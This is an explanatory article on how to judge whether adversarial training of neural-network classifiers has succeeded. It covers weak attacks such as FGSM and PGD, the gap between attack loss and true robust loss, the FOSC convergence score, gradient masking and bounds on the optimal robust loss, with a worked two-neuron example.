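# How to tell whether adversarial training has succeeded: weak attacks, failed optimisation and certificates of optimality

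## What adversarial training optimises and what its training loss can show

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, keep its answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to mislead it. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, on a set of labelled examples. Adversarial training first alters each example in whatever way seems to raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights on the altered version.

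The need for such a method became clear when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found hardly perceptible changes that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was much less damaging. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, networks still classified about half of the digits correctly after noise had made them barely readable, while changes found by search, with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread, reduced accuracy to zero. Robustness in this sense depends on the worst-case change, and testing a few random changes reveals very little about it.

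### The min-max objective

A worst case needs a boundary, and the perturbation set supplies it: the changes to an input that the attacker may make. The usual choice allows every change of at most ε in each coordinate. For a colour image with values from 0 to 255, ε = 8 means that each value may move up or down by 8. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the task as two nested problems, a form that later work has largely kept. Write θ for the weights, L for the loss, x for an input with label y, and δ for a change in the perturbation set. The true robust loss is

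R(θ) = average over the training examples of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

and training seeks the weights that make it smallest. The search for δ with the weights held fixed is the inner maximisation. The choice of θ is the outer minimisation. The lowest value that any weights of the given architecture can reach is the optimal robust loss, R*.

If the objective R(θ) is close to zero, no allowed change to any training example fools the network, because the maximum already covers all such changes. This guarantee does not extend to inputs outside the training set. However, nobody can compute R(θ) for a network of practical size; *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) treats the exact worst-case loss as infeasible to compute. The loss has many local maxima as a function of δ, so an uphill search can end at a low one. The outer problem is also non-convex,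 but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that large networks have more weights than they need to fit the data, which tends to make the loss surface benign. The inner search lacks this advantage because it has only as many free coordinates as the input.

### Attacks, the training loop and robust accuracy

In place of the true maximum, practitioners use an attack, an algorithm that looks for a damaging δ and returns the best it finds. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest one, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It treats the loss as if it were linear around x. A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so every coordinate should move by the full ε in the direction in which the loss rises:

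x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, to a logistic regression that distinguished threes from sevens, and the error rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the method relies on a linear approximation of the loss, so it may miss the worst input if the loss is nonlinear within the range of allowed perturbations.

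Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the perturbation set. For the usual box, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. PGD-10 takes ten steps. Many implementations start from a random point in the box, and some restart several times and keep the worst result.

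The training loop combines the two problems. For each batch of examples, it holds the weights fixed, runs the attack, replaces the examples with their perturbed versions, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at those perturbed inputs, and takes one gradient descent step. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack steps of size 2 with ε = 8. On MNIST they ran forty steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies the weight update by showing that the step lowers the worst-case loss itself if the attack has found a true maximiser and the loss is smooth. Mądry and colleagues noted that neither condition quite holds, since ReLU units put kinks in the loss and the attack only approximates the maximum, but the updates still worked in their experiments. The recipe has not changed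 much since, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still describes the standard practice as gradient steps on the weights that rely on an approximate solution of the inner problem.

The loss measured during adversarial training is the attack loss, A(θ), which is the training loss under the perturbations that the attack found. Papers usually add the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This figure depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same weights, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Each of these three attacked figures is only an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst allowed changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,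 gives the general rule: "a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness." The same caution applies to the method's first success. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-perturbed digits and cut the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but those test examples were also made with FGSM.

Loss and robust accuracy can also diverge. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose one allowed change to an input leaves a three-class network with probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of the others, and another change leaves it with 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for a wrong one. Only the second change causes a mistake, but the first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose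 the first. Everything that follows concerns the loss, because the training run minimises it.

### What a high or a low value can mean

*Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2022) lists among the defects of training with FGSM or PGD that it is "hard to monitor the training status": when the training loss is high, it can be unclear whether the network has reached satisfactory robustness or the training has failed. A companion paper, *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), describes a similar problem in ordinary training: when progress slows, the weights may or may not be near a local minimum, and that minimum may be spurious, meaning worse than the best one. Adversarial training has the same problem and a further one, because its loss is only an estimate of the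 quantity it is meant to minimise.

A little algebra separates the two doubts. Call R(θ) − A(θ) the inner gap, the amount by which the attack falls short of the worst case. Call R(θ) − R* the outer gap, the amount by which the trained weights fall short of the best weights. Adding and subtracting R(θ) and R* gives

A(θ) = R* + outer gap − inner gap

Neither gap can be negative. The attack searches the same set over which R(θ) takes the maximum, so the loss it finds cannot exceed that maximum, and R* is by definition the lowest value of R.

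Because the inner gap is subtracted, a weak attack lowers the reported loss and so cannot by itself explain a high one, a point the complaint of 2022 leaves open. If A(θ) is high, then R* plus the outer gap is at least as high, so either the task is hard for this architecture at this ε or the weights are poor. If A(θ) is low, the attack may be weak, with a large inner gap hiding a high R*, a large outer gap or both.

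A weak attack can still lead training to the wrong weights. The updates follow the gradient at the perturbed inputs, so if those inputs are not the worst ones, training minimises the wrong function. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) observed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training a sufficiently expressive model on a one-step attack has at least two very different kinds of global minimum, both with an attack loss near zero. In one, the model resists every allowed change. In the other, which they call degenerate, the loss bends so sharply near the data that the linear approximation behind FGSM fails, and the attack finds almost none of the damaging changes that exist (a form of gradient masking).

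Despite this misdirection, the reported loss ends at or below R* if the outer minimisation succeeds. The attack loss A never exceeds the true loss, so at the weights that minimise the true loss, A is at most R*. The minimum of A over all weights is therefore also at most R*. If a run ends with a reported loss above R*, it has failed to minimise A.

### Two tests

The identity contains three unknowns, and the training run gives only their combined value. Bounds on R* from outside the run can resolve this ambiguity in two situations.

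Suppose someone has proved that R* is at most U. If the final attack loss A(θ) is above U, the outer minimisation failed, however strong the attack was, because R(θ) is at least A(θ) and so the outer gap is at least A(θ) − U. Now suppose someone has proved that R* is at least B. If A(θ) is below B, the attack was weak, whatever the state of the weights, because R(θ) is at least R* and so the inner gap is at least B − A(θ). If A(θ) is between B and U, neither conclusion follows from the loss alone.

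Any weights with a proven robust loss give an upper bound on R*, even if they come from a different training run. Certified training is one source of such bounds. PGD under-approximates the inner maximum, whereas certified methods over-approximate it, so the loss they compute is never below R(θ) for the network being evaluated, and therefore never below R* for its architecture. A lower bound is harder to get because it has to hold for all weights at once. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) derives one for the error rate from the data alone. When training examples from different classes have overlapping perturbation sets, the attacker can turn them into the same input, and no classifier can label them all correctly. The bound holds for every possible classifier, and so for every architecture, though R* for a particular network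 may be well above it.

Both tests assume that the bound and the attack loss are for the same objective, with the same training data, perturbation set and loss function, including any penalty on the weights. The attack loss must also be computed over the whole training set with one fixed set of weights. The running average that training software commonly displays is unsuitable because it combines losses computed while the weights were changing.

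### A network with two neurons

An example small enough to solve by hand shows how misleading the reported number can be. There are two training inputs on a line, +1 with label +1 and −1 with label −1, and the attacker can move each by at most ε = 0.5. The network has no bias terms and two ReLU neurons, units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. One neuron handles positive inputs and the other negative ones, each with slope c, so the output is f(x) = cx. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

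Bai and colleagues add a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and this example uses β = 0.1. A neuron's slope is the product of its input weight and its output weight. For a slope of size c, the sum of their squares is smallest when both weights have size √c, which gives 2c. For two such neurons the sum is 4c, so the penalty is 0.05 × 4c = 0.2c.

The worst thing the attacker can do is to push each input towards zero, from 1 to 0.5 in size. The output there is 0.5c in size, and the true objective is

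R(c) = max(0, 1 − 0.5c) + 0.2c

R(c) equals 1 − 0.3c up to c = 2 and 0.2c beyond that, so its lowest value is 0.4, at c = 2. Letting the two slopes differ does not lower it further. No slope can do better, because max(0, z) is at least 0.4z for any number z, so R(c) is at least 0.4(1 − 0.5c) + 0.2c, which is 0.4 for every c. The convex program of Bai and colleagues certifies the same value without anyone having to guess the multiplier 0.4.

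If the attack does nothing, training minimises max(0, 1 − c) + 0.2c and settles at c = 1. The true robust loss there is 0.7, but the training loss is 0.2, which looks like a good result because it is half the optimal robust loss.

| Slope c | Attack loss, idle attack | True robust loss | Outer gap | Inner gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.775 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
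| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

If a run stops at the weights in the row for c = 0.75, its training loss is 0.4, equal to the optimum R*, but its true loss is almost twice as high. The attack underestimates the true loss by the same amount that the true loss exceeds the optimum, so the two gaps cancel. At c = 2 the same idle attack also gives a training loss of 0.4, but there the true loss is 0.4 too and the weights are optimal. Even someone who knows R* exactly can't tell the two runs apart from the training loss.

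Both tests work as expected. The one-line proof gives B = 0.4, so the report of 0.2 at c = 1 shows that the attack is too weak. At c = 0.75 the report is not below the bound, so the test is inconclusive. For the other test, suppose a run with a perfect attack stalls at c = 0.5 and reports 0.85. The weights at c = 2 prove that R* is at most 0.4, so the outer gap is at least 0.45.

FGSM becomes an idle attack on this problem once c passes 1. Below c = 1 it works perfectly, because the gradient points the right way and the loss is linear over the whole range of the move. Above 1, both clean inputs sit on the flat part of the hinge loss, where the gradient and its sign are zero, so FGSM doesn't move them. The reported loss drops from 0.7 to 0.2 as c passes 1, while the true loss stays at 0.7. Bai and colleagues encountered the flat part in their own experiments and gave it a very small slope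 so that the attacks still had a direction to follow.

Ranking training runs by their training loss can put them in exactly the wrong order when their attacks differ in strength. Suppose the attack moves each input by 0.25, half the allowed distance. Training then settles at c = 4/3, with a reported loss of about 0.27 and a true loss of 0.6. From no attack to half strength to full strength, the final reported loss rises from 0.2 to 0.27 to 0.4, while the true loss falls from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.4.

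### The loss of a model that ignores its input

A model that gives the same output for every input provides an easily computed upper bound on R*. Changing the input doesn't change the output, so the model's attack loss equals its true robust loss. With cross-entropy and K equally frequent classes, the best such model assigns each class probability 1/K and has a loss of log K, about 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. With the hinge loss, the output is zero and the loss is 1, as in the first row of the table. Almost any network can represent this constant model by setting its last layer to zero. Therefore, if the attack loss ends clearly above the constant model's loss, the outer minimisation has failed, by the first of the tests above.

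A loss at the reference level is harder to interpret, because it suggests that the network has learned to ignore its input but does not show whether a lower loss was possible. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into a uniform grey. All classes then look alike, so no lower loss is possible and R* is the reference level. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), a ResNet-18 (a common image network) trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, at either ε = 127/255, just under 0.5, or ε = 255/255. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that for linear models the best weights are all zero beyond some ε. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but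 some of their deep-network runs at large ε also ended in a constant classifier.

At more moderate ε, a training loss that stays high does not necessarily reflect the difficulty of the task. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training fails to reduce the training loss when ε is above about 0.35 on MNIST or about 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Training does succeed at such ε when it starts from weights already trained at a smaller ε. This is strong evidence that the high loss was due to the outer gap: better weights existed, but training from the usual starting point did not find them. It is not proof, because the lower loss is also measured with an attack, and only a proven bound on the robust loss of those weights would confirm that they are better.

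## The view that a strong attack makes the training loss trustworthy

A stronger attack can make the training loss informative. If the attack finds a change nearly as harmful as the worst one allowed, the inner gap almost vanishes, and a low training loss means the model is robust on the training data. Mądry and colleagues argued for this reading in 2017, using an experiment on the attack, training curves and a theorem about the weight updates. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) write that, since the many local maxima have similar values, "the effectiveness of the adversarial training is trustworthy" if PGD truly finds one of them.

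A perfect attack would still leave the outer gap, so the view also needs the weight updates to work.

### A hundred thousand starting points

PGD can stop at a low local maximum. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from random points in the box of allowed changes around images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets. In plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose in much the same way from every start and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starts for each of five images per dataset, continuing each run until its loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, but were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

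The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So there were many separate maxima of nearly equal height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system need only be secure against opponents with limited computing power. They also acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist.

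Their other attacks on CIFAR-10 fitted the conjecture. The network's accuracy was 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD, 46.8% against thirty steps with a different loss function, and at least 64.2% against images perturbed to fool other networks. On MNIST, however, restarts made more difference than the clustering would suggest. Accuracy was 93.2% against forty steps from one start, 90.4% with twenty starts, and 89.3% with twenty starts of a hundred steps each. The first of these attacks used the same settings as training, and it missed over a third of the mistakes that the strongest attack found.

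Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that random restarts explore less than they seem to, because random points in the box may be far apart as images and still produce almost the same outputs. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the outputs at two such points was 0.38. When they first took two gradient steps that pushed the outputs in a random direction, the distance rose to 6.41. They tried these starts on adversarially trained networks from Mądry's group, with twenty restarts and no extra computation. Accuracy fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. With tuned settings, including more steps, it fell to 44.00% and 88.13%. Better exploration therefore lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, which fits the conjecture about gradient-based attacks fairly well on these networks.

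### Maxima that gradients never reach

The worst allowed change may be one that no gradient leads to. If 100,000 random starts produce no outlier, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to one. But in many dimensions, even a large region can have a tiny share of the volume. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a box half as wide in every pixel fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the original box, or about 10⁻²³⁶. PGD can reach a maximum in such a region from far outside it if the loss slopes towards it, but the loss may not. Three ReLU neurons can build a narrow spike along one direction of the input, and the spike doesn't affect the gradient outside it.

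*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in searching the settings of a program that generates scenes. A search that eventually covers the whole space will approach the worst case, but it may need arbitrarily many samples. Without a limit on how fast the loss can change between neighbouring points, nobody can tell whether the search has converged.

A loss that levels off also doesn't show that the attack has found the maximum. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the loss under twenty steps of PGD levelled off on an ordinarily trained network and on two adversarially trained ones. The final average losses of the two robust networks differed by only 0.052, and the paper concludes that average loss is not a reliable way to compare the robustness of such models.

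Training can also make the attack worse, because weight updates lower the loss only at the points the attack finds. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses an adversarial loss in a method for interpreting a language model's weights. Its training attack saves computation by keeping one set of perturbations from batch to batch and improving it by three steps each time. The paper warns that training might trap this attack at a local extremum, "rendering the adversarial loss useless", so its evaluation starts a new attack for every batch and runs it for more steps.

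### The training curves

Mądry and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy loss on perturbed examples throughout training, for one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. They gave PGD a single random start per example, reasoning that each example would get a new start the next time it came up. The loss fell steadily on both datasets, and they took this as a sign that they were solving the original min-max problem. The final loss was lower for larger networks, while some small ones predicted the same class for every input.

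A falling attack loss means a falling true loss only if the gap between them does not grow in the meantime. The gap can grow when the attack is weak. In their own experiments, the same CIFAR-10 architecture trained against FGSM classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under seven steps of PGD.

Even with a strong attack, the curve does not show how close the loss is to R*. The CIFAR-10 curve drops sharply several times, each time when the training schedule reduced the step size of the weight updates. If the attack was equally strong before and after each drop, better weights existed and the loss just before the drop was above the optimum. The loss at the end of the curve could also be above the optimum.

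### Danskin's theorem

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it is not obvious that one may hold it fixed while computing the gradient for a weight update. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is correct. For a single example, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and φ(θ) for its maximum over the allowed δ. Suppose that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, that g is differentiable in θ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, namely

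φ′(θ; h) = max over worst-case δ of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ)

where the maximum runs only over the perturbations that attain φ(θ). If there is just one, δ*, then φ is differentiable and

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

φ(θ) is never less than g(θ, δ*) for any weights θ, and the two are equal at the current weights. Their difference therefore has a minimum there, so their slopes must be equal at that point.

The same rule for updating the weights can help or harm, depending on which inputs the attack supplies. In the two-neuron example, the true objective is 1 − 0.3c when the slope c is 1.5. The gradient at the worst-case inputs is therefore −0.3, and an update moves c up towards the optimum at 2. At the unperturbed inputs, the hinge loss is zero, so only the penalty contributes to the gradient, which is +0.2. An update then moves c down, away from the optimum.

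Mądry and colleagues drew the corollary that if δ is any maximiser and the gradient at δ is not zero, a small step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that this can fail when several perturbations tie for the highest loss.

They also answered their own two objections, about ReLU units and approximate maximisers. They expected training never to land exactly on a ReLU kink, because the kinks form a set of measure zero. When PGD stops at a local maximum, one can apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations within which that point has the highest loss. The update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. This is a reasonable argument that the update lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found, but the loss at a worse perturbation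 outside the set may rise at the same time.

Later work has narrowed these gaps in the theory but not closed them. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for approximate maximisers. This version still requires a continuously differentiable function and points that come close to the true maximum, and there is no way to confirm that an attack on a deep network has found such points. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that networks with kinks need a more general theorem, and that mistaking another point for a maximiser can produce a zero direction, which stops gradient descent.

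### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that the outer minimisation succeeds in extremely wide networks. In these networks, moving every weight slightly is enough to change the output substantially. Training can therefore stay close to the random initial weights, where the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel or "lazy" regime. If the loss is convex in the output, it is then nearly convex in the weights too.

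Their theorem allows any attack that stays within the perturbation set, even one that leaves the inputs unchanged. Let R_near be the lowest true robust loss of any weights within a radius r (in suitable units) of the initial ones, and τ a tolerance. At some step of training, with high probability,

A(θ) ≤ R_near + τ

For a deep ReLU network with H layers, the proof requires a width of at least the order of both r⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and the square of the input dimension. With r = 1, H = 10 and τ = 0.1, the first expression is 10²³. The deep version also requires training to pull the weights back whenever they leave the radius, which ordinary training does not do.

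Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, give a particularly clear form of the argument by treating training as a repeated game. In each round, the attack picks perturbed examples and the network takes a gradient step to reduce its loss on them. A standard result on online convex optimisation implies that the network's average loss is at most slightly above the loss that any fixed weights nearby would have had on the same examples. The fixed weights' loss on those examples cannot exceed their robust loss, which is their loss under the worst possible perturbations, so the network's average loss under the attack is at most slightly above those weights' robust loss.

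Adding the inner gap to both sides gives

R(θ) ≤ R_near + τ + inner gap

For these networks, this is an exact version of the view that a strong attack makes the training loss trustworthy. If the attack is perfect, training comes within τ of the best weights nearby. The theorem still holds when the attack does nothing, but the inner gap can then be so large that the bound on R(θ) is useless. The idle attack on the two-neuron network likewise produced a low reported loss at poor weights. Gao and colleagues list as one limitation of their work that the guarantee covers only the attack used in training.

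Whether the loss becomes small depends on R_near. Gao and colleagues assume that examples with different labels have separate perturbation sets, and that some function in the class associated with the neural tangent kernel fits every allowed version of every training example. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently wide two-layer network with smooth units reaches an attack loss below any chosen τ. For squared ReLU units, they do not assume that such a function exists, but the required width then grows exponentially with the input dimension.

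Zhang and colleagues avoid both the assumption and the exponential dependence on dimension for two-layer ReLU networks. They scale the inputs to length 1 and require every two training inputs to be at least s apart, where s is more than twice the attack radius ρ. For n training examples and γ = s(s − 2ρ), they prove that a width polynomial in the input dimension and in (n/τ)^(1/γ) is enough to guarantee two results. Some weights near the initial ones have a true robust loss of at most τ, and training brings the attack loss down to τ. The first result implies that R* ≤ τ, so if the training loss stayed above τ at such a width, the outer minimisation would have failed.

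The exponent 1/γ is harmless unless some examples are close together. Suppose the two closest of 50,000 images are 0.3 apart and the attack radius is 0.05. Then γ is 0.06, and with τ = 0.1 the term (n/τ)^(1/γ) is about 10⁹⁵. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out the few examples that are too close to others and accepting errors on them.

Robust networks may not exist as close to the initial weights as Gao and colleagues assume. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks of width m in which no neuron's weights move further than a constant multiple of 1/√m from their initial values. For inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, a single gradient step of length about 1/√d changes the predicted class. With high probability, every network in this regime has a robust error of at least 90%, including any that adversarial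 training finds there. Wang and colleagues conclude that the assumption of Gao and colleagues may be false. The result probably does not apply to the existence proof of Zhang and colleagues, which lets the weights move further when there are more examples or when examples are closer together.

The theory still depends heavily on extremely wide networks. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) derives its results for regression in the limit of infinite width. It leaves open what happens at finite width and in networks whose internal features change during training.

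### Proofs about the attack itself

The convergence proofs do not examine the inner gap, but two other papers analyse it directly. Deng and colleagues studied PGD on a two-layer network with smooth units, a squared loss and a small Euclidean perturbation set. If the width is at least of the order of d^(5/2), PGD gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps. They also found that scaling the inputs down makes the local maxima concentrate more, which may partly explain the similar values reported in 2017. However, the proof covers only random initial weights, before training has reshaped the loss around the attack, and it does not show that the local maximum is the highest one.

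Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, obtained a stronger result by changing what the attack maximises. With two classes, label y = ±1 and output f, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)). Their attack maximises −log(1 + e^(yf)) instead. Both expressions rise as yf falls, so they have the same worst perturbation. But when the network is confidently right, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero while the gradient of the replacement remains large, so PGD can still make progress.

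Mianjy and Arora prove that, for two-layer networks of any width with leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative inputs, this attack finds a nearly optimal perturbation whenever some perturbation makes the network wrong by a sufficient margin. They also show that training against the attack leads to a low rate of such errors on new data as well. The training result requires the two classes to be linearly separable with a margin larger than the attack radius, and they acknowledge that such data do not require a neural network.

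## The view that the attack is the first thing to suspect

An unfinished attack lowers the reported loss and misdirects the weight updates. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training is hard to monitor or improve without a measure of how well the attack has solved its optimisation problem, and they proposed one. Other researchers also suspect the attack first, but they question the gradients it follows or the quantity it maximises.

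### A score for unfinished attacks

Nobody knows how high an attack could have pushed the loss, but the score of Wang and colleagues, the first-order stationary condition or FOSC, has a known target of zero. Let x⁰ be the original input, xᵏ the perturbed input after k steps, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at xᵏ. Then

FOSC(xᵏ) = max over allowed x of ⟨x − xᵏ, g⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. This is the largest further rise in the loss that a linear approximation at xᵏ predicts for any allowed move. It can't be negative, because staying at xᵏ is an allowed move.

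To compute it, write x − xᵏ as (x − x⁰) − (xᵏ − x⁰). Only the first part depends on x. As with FGSM, it is largest when every coordinate moves by the full ε along the gradient's sign, which contributes ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. So

FOSC(xᵏ) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x⁰, g⟩

In an example with three pixels and ε = 0.1, the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and the current perturbation is (0.1, −0.04, −0.1). The first term is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, the second is 0.2 + 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.19, and the score is 0.16. The first pixel contributes nothing because it is already at the correct edge of its range. The second is short of its correct edge and contributes 0.06. The third is at the wrong edge and contributes 0.10. If the gradient stayed the same, changing the last two perturbations to −0.1 and 0.1 would bring the score to zero.

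A positive score proves that the attack has not reached a local maximum, since some small allowed step would still raise the loss. If the loss were concave in the input, it would never rise above its linear approximation, and the score would be an upper bound on the inner gap for that example. The loss of a deep network is not concave, so even a score of zero does not bound the gap.

### What the score tracked in training

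Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255, attacked test images in the same way, and sorted the results into twenty groups by score. Groups with lower scores had lower accuracy and higher loss, and the relation was roughly linear. When they tracked twenty images through each step of the attack, the score approached zero for all of them, but the loss levelled off at very different values.

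They then compared training runs with twenty attack steps each, varying the step size between runs from ε down to ε/8. In the last pass through the training data, the losses had almost the same distribution in every run, but the networks were not equally robust. The most robust networks came from steps of ε/2 or ε/4, and the scores in those runs clustered most tightly around zero. This is good evidence that runs with matching training losses can differ in robustness, though it comes from a handful of runs with one small network. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40, at a step size of ε/6, changed robustness, scores and losses very little.

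They also found that scores were much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the attack converged most easily early in training, before the network had learned much. Replacing PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs made the final network more robust and raised the share of late-training examples with scores below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%. This complicates the view, because requiring a well-converged attack from the first epoch would have ruled out the run that produced the more robust network.

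Wang and colleagues built a training schedule on this, with a limit on the score that starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero by epoch 100 of 120. PGD stops perturbing an example once its score is below the limit, so training uses weak perturbations early and strong ones late. On the large CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used, the schedule raised accuracy from 56.1% to 63.5% under FGSM and from 45.8% to 48.7% under twenty steps of PGD. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.3% to 85.0%. The gain was only from 46.8% to 47.3% under an attack that maximises a difference between logits, the network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to attacks that maximise cross-entropy.

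They also proved a convergence theorem. If every attack ends with a score of at most δ, then as training continues, the average squared gradient of the true robust loss falls to a floor proportional to δ. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout the box. Under that assumption the loss has a single maximum and no flat regions, which excludes the cases in which the score is misleading. The theorem also guarantees only a nearly stationary point in the weights, where the outer gap may still be large.

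### A perfect score from a vanished gradient

If g is zero, both terms of the closed form are zero for any xᵏ. On the two-neuron network at slope 1.5, the hinge loss is flat at the clean inputs, so an attack that leaves those inputs unchanged gets a perfect score, even though the worst allowed inputs would raise the loss from 0 to 0.25.

This also happens in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one ordinarily trained ResNet-20, the input gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero on all 1,000 test images, so the closed form would have given every image a perfect FOSC.

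The zero gradients come from rounding in computer arithmetic. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For one filled-in mark, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. In 32-bit arithmetic this became zero and the other probability became one, which made the difference and every gradient computed from it exactly zero. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

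A cross-entropy attack on this network left accuracy at 100% even at ε = 255/255, where the attacker may replace the image with any other. An attack on the difference between the logits lowered accuracy to 50% at ε = 64/255 and to zero at 255/255. But neither attack caused any mistakes at ε = 8/255 or below. Vanished gradients make a robustness figure untrustworthy, but they don't prove that the network is fragile.

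### The warning signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking means that damaging perturbations exist but the gradients don't lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations without a usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradients vanished or exploded. With attacks tailored to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

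They also listed behaviours that suggest masking, most of which involve comparing two attacks. A simple inequality shows how much such a comparison can prove. Suppose a second attack on the same weights, with the same perturbation set, reaches a loss of A′. The true robust loss is at least A′, so

inner gap ≥ A′ − A

If a second attack does better than the first, the first attack's inner gap is at least as large as the improvement. But the gap may still be large when the second attack does no better, because both may have missed the same perturbations.

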